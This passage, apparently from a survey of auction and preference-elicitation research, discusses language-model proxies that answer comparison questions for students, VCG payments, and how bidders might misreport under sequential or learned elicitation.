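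Answers that are 72 per cent accurate can improve on a form that agreed with 84 per cent of students' choices in the laboratory, because the two figures come from different questions. Many of the laboratory comparisons were easy, while the software deliberately selects questions about schedules whose order is uncertain. In the MLCM simulations, the model's predictions matched students' answers to the selected questions only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, so on questions that hard, a proxy that is right 72 per cent of the time adds information.

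### Why an unreliable proxy can still help

The software has to learn from the proxy's answers without trusting them too much. As in the logistic model described earlier, it converts the predicted difference in value between two schedules into a probability. Let p be the probability it gives to the answer that the proxy actually chose. The usual penalty in training is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A few wrong answers can therefore distort the model badly. Soumalias and colleagues use a penalty called generalised cross-entropy instead:

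penalty = (1 − p^q)/q

q is a number between 0 and 1. When q is 1, the penalty is 1 − p, which is at most 1. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches the usual penalty.

They state that as long as the proxy's accuracy is above 50 per cent, the student's true valuation minimises this penalty, even though some of the answers are wrong. The case of q = 1 shows why. Suppose the student prefers schedule X to schedule Y, the proxy answers correctly with probability a, and the model gives X a probability of r. The expected penalty is

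a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a − (2a − 1)r

If a is more than one half, the penalty falls as r rises, so the model does best by ranking X above Y with full confidence, just as it would if every answer were right. If a is exactly one half, the answers contain no information. If a is lower, they lead the model to rank Y above X.

The proof requires a symmetric penalty, one where the penalties for the two possible answers add up to the same total whatever the model predicts. With q = 1, that total is always 1. But the experiments used q = 0.3, for which it varies between about 1.25 and 3.33, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. The practical effect is limited, because if the proxy is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected penalty with q = 0.3 is smallest when r is about 77 per cent, and the model still favours the right schedule. In the experiments, replacing the q = 0.3 penalty with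 the usual one reduced the gain from 19.3 to 8.3 per cent.

The proof's assumption that every comparison has the same chance of error is a bigger problem. The justification given is that a comparison has only one wrong answer, but comparisons can still differ in difficulty. Suppose a student hates evening classes and forgets to say so. The proxy might be right on 95 per cent of the comparisons without evening classes and on 10 per cent of those with them. If evening classes appear in a fifth of the comparisons, its overall accuracy is 78 per cent, yet the model will learn that the student likes evening classes.

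Accuracy above 50 per cent is also not enough in practice, even when errors are random. Soumalias and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model with software that answered correctly with a fixed probability.

| Accuracy | Change in the value of students' schedules |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

At 55 per cent accuracy, students would have been better off with the form alone. The proposition describes which valuation minimises the expected penalty, but a model trained on a few hundred noisy answers can learn a valuation far from that one. The table also suggests that the language model's errors are not random. Its answers were 72 per cent accurate and produced a gain of 19.3 per cent, while answers with random errors produced a gain of 26.5 per cent at 70 per cent accuracy. The difference is only just statistically significant,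 but one would expect it if the language model repeatedly makes the same kinds of mistake.

### The people were simulated too

In both studies, language models also played the people whom the proxies questioned. This is the main reason to be cautious about the results.

Huang and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o mini, for the bidders and the proxies. The model wrote a description of each bidder, including the values of a few bundles, and then worked out the values of the other bundles. For example, it valued an iPad Air with an older Apple Pencil at $612 for Cecilia. It started with $600 for the tablet, added an estimated $80 for the pencil, and subtracted 10 per cent because it was not the Pro version. When a proxy later fills in missing values, it uses the same model to reproduce this kind of reasoning. A real artist might value the bundle differently because she already owns an old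 pencil or refuses to use one. Huang and colleagues checked that a Google model produced similar values from the same descriptions. This is evidence that the descriptions are clear, but it doesn't show that the values are realistic.

The course experiment has a different weakness, which is that its simulated students remember more in their statements than on the form. On the form, they make realistic mistakes and leave half of the courses blank. But a language model writes their statements from their true preferences, with instructions to cover every group of courses that complement or overlap with one another. Some of the 19.3 per cent gain must come from this difference and not from the use of ordinary language.

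The gain was much smaller when Soumalias and colleagues asked for shorter statements. It fell to 10.4 per cent at about 180 words and to 6.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant, at about 80 words. Few students may want to write several paragraphs about every course combination, especially if they entered only one adjustment on a form that allowed 300. The experiment also gave every course unlimited seats, so it did not test whether the method helps when students compete for places.

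Both studies relied on small models from 2024, and newer ones should extract more from the same statement. In a pilot with OpenAI's o1, which reasons at greater length, accuracy rose above 80 per cent before the researchers stopped because of the cost. Judging by the test with random errors, an improvement of that size could help a lot. But even a stronger model can't account for a student's dislike of evening classes if the student never mentions it and the model doesn't ask.

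Huang and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with human bidders as a next step. Budish and Kessler's method would suit these experiments because it doesn't require researchers to know anyone's true valuation. Students could fill in the form, either write a statement or talk to a proxy, and then choose between pairs of schedules. Researchers could compare how often the form and the proxy predict those choices, focusing on the close ones. They could also repeat some questions to measure how consistently the students answer.

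## Does elicitation change the incentive to answer truthfully?

Bidders sometimes give wrong answers on purpose. If the winners of the three-slot auction had to pay whatever they said their slots were worth, both airlines would understate their values. Economists have a payment rule that removes this incentive when bidders report their full valuations at once. The rule gives a weaker guarantee against lying when the auctioneer asks questions one at a time, and a weaker one still when the auctioneer stops before learning enough to find the best division.

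### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, every bidder reports a value for every bundle, and the auctioneer chooses the division with the highest total. Each bidder then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = others' best total without this bidder − others' total in the chosen division

The table applies the rule to the three-slot auction, in thousands of dollars.

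| | Airline 1 | Airline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | A and B | C |
| Own value | 10 | 4 |
| Other airline's best total without it | 4 | 11 |
| Other airline's total in the chosen division | 4 | 10 |
| Payment | 0 | 1 |
| Surplus | 10 | 3 |

Airline 1 pays nothing because Airline 2 gets the one slot it needs with or without Airline 1. Airline 2 pays 1 because Airline 1 would otherwise have had C as well, which would have added 1 to Airline 1's value.

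A bidder's surplus is its own true value plus the others' reported total, minus an amount its report cannot change. The auctioneer maximises the sum of the reported values, so a bidder who reports truthfully makes the auctioneer maximise that bidder's surplus. For example, Airline 2 wins C at a price of 1 if it claims any value above 1 for a slot, and wins nothing if it claims less, so no claim gets it the slot for less than 1. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a bidder whatever the others report.

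### Questions that reveal other bidders' answers

When an auctioneer asks questions one at a time, a bidder may learn from a question what its rivals have said. Suppose the auctioneer is selling a single slot, worth 10 to Airline X and 6 to Airline Y. With one item, the VCG rule makes the winner pay the other bidder's reported value. The auctioneer asks X for its value first, then tells Y the answer and asks for Y's value.

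Y could answer 0 if X has said less than 8, and otherwise name a figure just below X's. X would then pay almost 10 if it truthfully said 10 but nothing if it said 7, so truth-telling is no longer a dominant strategy for X. This strategy costs Y nothing, because Y loses in both cases. In a sealed auction, Y could not react to X's answer.

Truthful answering is still an ex post equilibrium here, meaning that each bidder does best by answering truthfully as long as the others do too, whatever everyone's valuations are. If Y truthfully says 6, X cannot do better than saying 10, even if it knows Y's value. An ex post equilibrium is weaker than a dominant strategy because it assumes that rivals are truthful, but stronger than a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which truth only has to be best on average, given what each bidder believes about the others.

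Any series of questions that leads to the VCG division and payments makes truthful answering an ex post equilibrium. Truthful rivals answer according to their valuations, whatever the questions reveal to them, so a bidder who lies consistently can do no better than by reporting a false valuation in a sealed VCG auction, where truth is best. But Lahaie and Lubin point out that a bidder can also give answers that fit no valuation, such as asking for A at one set of prices and refusing it later when only A has become cheaper. Auctioneers need extra rules to exclude such answers.

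### Extra questions for the payments

The auctioneer may need more information to set the payments than to choose the winners. In the first section, three answers from Airline 1 were enough to prove that the best division gives it A and B. One of those answers was that adding C to A and B is worth less than 4 to Airline 1. Airline 2 pays the value that C would add for Airline 1, so the auctioneer knows only that the payment is between 0 and 4. To set it, the auctioneer has to ask Airline 1 another question, although the answer cannot change who wins.

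With n bidders, the auctioneer has to solve n + 1 problems: finding the best division for the whole group and, for each bidder, the best division among the others. Some earlier auctions ran a separate series of prices for each problem. Lahaie and Lubin object that bidders have no reason to answer carefully when their answers can only affect someone else's payment. The extra question about C has this weakness because Airline 1 gains nothing by working out the right answer, although it gains nothing by lying either.

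Their alternative uses a single series of prices that ends at universal competitive equilibrium prices. These prices clear the market for the whole group and would still clear it if any one bidder left. Suppose Airline 1 can have any one or two slots for free but must pay 1 for all three, while Airline 2 must pay 1 for any bundle. These prices support the best division with both airlines present, and each airline would be content to take all three slots if the other left.

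The auctioneer can calculate the VCG payments from these prices. Without Airline 2, it could sell all three slots to Airline 1 for 1. In the actual division, Airline 1's bundle has a price of 0. Airline 2 pays the difference, which is 1. The auctioneer doesn't have to learn that A and B are worth 10 to Airline 1.

Lahaie and Lubin tested the method on a simulated loan auction based on statistics from the Bank of England. When prices rose, it took no more rounds than an auction that found only ordinary clearing prices, and it used about a tenth as many demand queries as an auction with separate price series. When prices fell, it typically took 11 per cent more rounds. The bidders had simple valuations without complements, so the increase in rounds could be larger in a spectrum auction.

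Conen and Sandholm's search, which starts from each bidder's favourite bundles, needs no extra value queries to compute the payments. In the earlier example with two items, the best division gives A to bidder 1, who values it at 4, and B to bidder 2, who values it at 6. Earlier queries in the search had already shown that both items together are worth 8 to bidder 1 and 9 to bidder 2. The payments are therefore 9 − 6 = 3 for bidder 1 and 8 − 4 = 4 for bidder 2. Conen and Sandholm prove that the search always provides the values needed for the payments, because it examines every more valuable combination before it reaches the best feasible one. The disadvantage is that the search requires queries about many infeasible combinations first.

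### When the auctioneer stops early

Large auctions have to stop before the auctioneer can be sure of the best way to divide the items. If the auctioneer then applies the VCG formula to the answers so far, answering truthfully is no longer guaranteed to be a bidder's best strategy, because a bidder can influence what the auctioneer asks next.

Brero and colleagues give an example in which a bidder gains by answering untruthfully in MLCA, their auction that uses learned models to choose value queries. Bidder 1 wants only one of two items, and values A at 2 and B at 1.1. Bidder 2 values each item at 1 and both at 2. The auctioneer can ask each bidder only two questions, and starts by asking bidder 1 about B. If bidder 1 truthfully says 1.1, the auctioneer never asks about A alone, and bidder 1 gets B and pays 1, for a surplus of 0.1. If bidder 1 says 0.9, the auctioneer asks about A next, and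 bidder 1 gets A, also for 1, with a surplus of 1.

The lie raises welfare from 2.1 to 3 because it leads the auctioneer to a better division it would otherwise have missed. Bidder 1 could achieve the same result honestly if the rules let it volunteer that A is worth 2. MLCA therefore lets bidders submit a limited number of "push bids", which are values for bundles the auctioneer has not asked about.

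### Partial answers and small gains from lying

Another approach is to accept that bidders can gain by lying, but limit how much they can gain. Hyafil and Boutilier take this approach in *Regret-Based Incremental Partial Revelation Mechanisms*. The auctioneer knows only a set of possible valuations for each bidder and chooses a division by minimax regret. They suggest asking questions that reduce uncertainty about both the division and the payments.

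In the companion paper *Mechanism Design with Partial Revelation*, Hyafil and Boutilier study the case where each bidder reports once. The designer divides the possible valuations into a fixed number of sets, and each bidder reports only which set contains its own valuation. In their model, no such mechanism can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, and weakening the requirement to Bayes-Nash equilibrium does not solve the problem. They therefore aim for mechanisms that are approximately truthful.

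A bound on the gain from lying follows from the VCG argument. Suppose that, whatever sets the bidders report, the chosen division is never more than ε below the best welfare for any valuations in those sets. The auctioneer picks one valuation from each reported set as a stand-in and uses the other bidders' stand-ins to calculate a bidder's payment. For the chosen division x, the bidder's surplus is

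own true value of x + others' stand-in values of x − a figure the bidder cannot change

If the bidder is truthful, its true valuation and the others' stand-ins all belong to the reported sets. The sum of the first two terms is therefore at most ε below its maximum. A lie can at best reach that maximum, so

gain from lying ≤ ε

The bound holds whatever the other bidders report. If ε is small, bidders may not bother to lie. To find a profitable lie, a bidder in a large auction would have to work out more of its own valuation than the auctioneer asks for, guess its rivals' valuations, and simulate the mechanism. Honesty is the better choice if that effort outweighs a gain of at most ε.

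But a bidder can sometimes gain by lying without doing any research. Suppose two airlines compete for one slot and report its value to them only as one of the ranges 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6, and so on. The airline with the higher range wins, Airline Y wins ties, and the winner pays the bottom of the loser's range. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when both airlines' ranges are the same. If the slot is worth 5.9 to Airline X and Y reports 4 to 6, X loses the tie by reporting honestly, but if it claims 6 to 8, it wins, pays 4 and gains 1.9.

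X should always claim the range above its own, even if it knows nothing about Y. The lie changes the result only when Y reports X's true range, and X then pays no more than the slot is worth to it. The bound of 2 is correct, but it does not deter the lie, which cannot leave X worse off. With one slot, the auctioneer can fix the problem by charging X the lowest value with which it could have won, which is 6 here. Hyafil and Boutilier's impossibility result means that no such fix makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy in their more general model.

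The size of the auction also matters. In the Canadian spectrum auction, an ε of 1 per cent of revenue would be over $50 million, which could justify the cost of hiring many consultants to look for a gain of that size. A designer can make ε smaller by using narrower sets, but bidders then have to reveal more. *Partial Revelation Automated Mechanism Design* (2007) uses optimisation software to balance the amount of communication, the possible gain from lying and the quality of the outcome.

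Bidders may also give a range because that is all they know. If a company thinks a licence is worth between 8 and 12, it has no single true value to report, so even a full VCG auction has no dominant strategy for it. Welfare can then be extremely low in the worst case, even if bidders avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) prove that the VCG auction performs very well, even in combinatorial auctions, if bidders instead minimise their maximum regret. With one licence for sale, this company would bid 10, since it could then regret its bid by at most 2.

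### The communication price of truthfulness

Cooperating bidders can guarantee a share of the maximum welfare with polynomial communication, but the guarantees are much worse if the mechanism must also make truthful answering an equilibrium. For m items and general valuations, the approximation ratio rises from order √m to roughly m in the best deterministic truthful mechanisms that Qiu and colleagues describe. For subadditive valuations, which have no complements, it rises from 2 to roughly √m. With a hundred items, ignoring constants and logarithms, requiring truthfulness would reduce the guaranteed share from a tenth to a hundredth for general valuations and from a half to a tenth for subadditive ones.

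These ratios matter most when there are many bidders. With only five, selling everything as one lot guarantees a fifth of the maximum welfare, and bidders have no incentive to misreport their values if the winner pays the second-highest bid.

The gap exists because VCG payments do not generally make truthful answers optimal when the auctioneer uses approximate methods. If the auctioneer may miss the best division, a bidder can gain by steering the auctioneer towards a better one, as in the MLCA example. One solution is to fix a limited list of divisions in advance and always find the best one on that list. VCG payments then make truthful answers optimal, but the list may leave out all the good divisions. Selling everything as one lot is the simplest case, with one division on the list for each possible winner.

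Researchers have proved only a small part of this gap to be unavoidable. Qiu and colleagues consider three or more bidders, some with subadditive valuations and others who each want one particular bundle. They report that no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve a ratio better than 1 + √3 (about 2.73), so none can guarantee more than 37 per cent of the maximum welfare. Cooperating bidders can guarantee 50 per cent if their number grows no faster than the logarithm of m. With many more bidders of both kinds, the best cooperative ratio approaches 3, so the limit of 2.73 no longer shows that truthful mechanisms do worse than cooperating bidders. For two XOS bidders, an earlier proof shows that truthful mechanisms can guarantee only slightly less than the 75 per cent that cooperating bidders can, but its method does not extend to three.

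Randomisation helps a great deal. For general valuations, randomised truthful mechanisms match the ratio of order √m that is possible when bidders cooperate. For subadditive valuations, they achieve a ratio of order (log log m)³, which grows far more slowly than √m. A typical design sets prices using the answers of a random group of bidders, then lets the others buy what they want at those prices. These buyers cannot influence the prices they face, so they have no reason to lie. However, these guarantees hold only on average, and a government may not want to use a lottery to decide which telephone companies can buy spectrum.

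### Activity rules

Spectrum auctions mostly rely on rules that make particular lies harder. Activity rules limit what a bidder can ask for based on its earlier choices. They discourage bidders from hiding their interest until the last moment and limit misleading bids in the supplementary round of a clock auction.

A points rule gives each licence a number of points and forbids bidders from switching to a bundle with more points as prices rise. This can prevent honest bidding. Suppose licence X has two points and licence Y has one. A company that switches from X to Y because X has become expensive cannot switch back, even if the price of Y later doubles.

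Revealed-preference rules instead require a bidder's choices to be consistent with one another. If a bidder asked for bundle R in some round, its later bid for another bundle S must satisfy

bid for S ≤ bid for R + price of S − price of R

with prices from that round. A truthful bidder always meets this condition, because it would otherwise have asked for S.

The clock auction for the three slots ended at a price of $1,200 per slot, with Airline 1 asking for A and B. Suppose the auction uses VCG payments and Airline 1 wants to hurt its rival, Airline 2. Airline 1 truthfully bids $10,000 for A and B but bids $13,900 for all three slots, which it values at $11,000. The best division still totals $14,000, which is more than $13,900, so Airline 1 wins the same slots and still pays nothing. But Airline 2's payment rises from $1,000 to $3,900. Under the revealed-preference rule, Airline 1 can bid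 at most $11,200 for all three slots, $1,200 more than its bid for A and B, which limits Airline 2's payment to $1,200.

Soumalias and colleagues argue that these rules also suit their MLHCA auction, which uses demand queries followed by value queries. A consistency rule works even when prices fall between rounds, as they can under MLHCA. They prove that if a bidder's answers fit no valuation, no setting of its neural network can reproduce them all, so the error left after training will reveal the inconsistency. In practice, error can also remain because training stopped too soon. Neither the rule nor the network can detect a bidder that lies consistently.

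### Core-selecting payments

VCG payments can be very low. Suppose Airline P will pay 10 for two slots together, Airline Q will pay 10 for the first slot, and Airline R will pay 10 for the second. Q and R win and each pays 0, so the seller earns nothing even though P offered 10. Q pays 0 because the other airlines could get a total value of at most 10 without Q, and R already gets 10 when Q takes part. The same reasoning applies to R.

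*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) describes the design of payment rules as a search for simple incentives and acceptable revenue. A core-selecting rule requires payments high enough that no group of bidders would offer the seller more for a different division. Here, Q and R must pay at least 10 between them. VCG-nearest, the rule spectrum auctions often use, takes the lowest total that meets the core conditions and divides it to bring the payments as close as possible to the VCG payments. Under this rule, Q and R would pay 5 each.

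This rule is not truthful. If Q claims that its slot is worth only 4, the VCG payments become 0 for Q and 6 for R, and the nearest core payments are 2 and 8. Q saves 3 by lying. But if R also claims 4, their bids add up to 8 and P wins both slots. The risk of losing may keep bidders fairly honest, depending on what they know about one another.

In simulations of the Canadian auction with all bidders truthful, the choice of payment rule had little effect on MLCA's revenue. Brero and colleagues report that VCG payments were 40.5 per cent of the maximum welfare and VCG-nearest payments were 40.7 per cent. In the ordinary clock auction, they were 30.0 and 34.5 per cent.

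### Incentives in learned auctions

MLCA and MLHCA cannot guarantee the VCG outcome, so they imitate it. To calculate a bidder's payment, the auctioneer needs to know how well the others could have done without that bidder. Both auctions therefore use many of their value queries to ask about divisions of the items that leave one bidder out. According to Soumalias and colleagues, three of every four queries chosen using the learned models in MLCA are of this kind. The auctioneer also shuffles the queries, so a bidder can't easily tell which ones affect only a rival's payment. This partly addresses Lahaie and Lubin's worry about careless answers.

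Brero and colleagues prove that truthful answering is an ex post equilibrium under two assumptions:

- **Independence:** If the others are truthful, a bidder's answers do not change the total value that the auctioneer finds for the others without that bidder.
- **Efficiency:** If everyone is truthful, the auctioneer finds the best division.

Under the first assumption, a bidder can gain only by increasing the total value of the chosen division, but under the second, that total is already as high as possible.

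Neither assumption is strictly true. The first fails because a bidder's answers affect which questions its rivals get, and so what the auctioneer learns about them. The second nearly held in the smaller simulated markets, where MLHCA found the best division in all 50 auctions in each of the global synergy and single-region models, and in 49 of 50 in the local synergy model. But MLHCA fell well short of the best division in the Canadian model, so the proof does not apply to the kind of auction for which governments would most want it.

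Brero and colleagues also tested a manipulation directly. One bidder answered truthfully about bundles it might win and exaggerated the value of the others, so that its rivals would seem less competitive and its own payment would fall. They gave this bidder information that no real bidder would have, including the best welfare possible with each bundle. In the Canadian model, a national bidder's average surplus was 1,859 when it answered truthfully and between 1,838 and 1,883 when it exaggerated. None of the differences was statistically significant.

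This is encouraging, but the test could easily have missed a gain of 5 per cent, because each average came from only 50 auctions and had a standard error of about 90 to 96. The researchers also tried only one type of lie, with one liar at a time. Like the VCG auction, MLCA is vulnerable to bidders who collude or who want to harm a rival, and the researchers left both problems to future work.

Changes that improve learning may also weaken incentives. Soumalias and colleagues warn that linking the bidders' networks, as Maruo and Kashima do, gives a bidder a more direct way to influence what the auctioneer believes about its rivals. This makes the independence assumption harder to defend.
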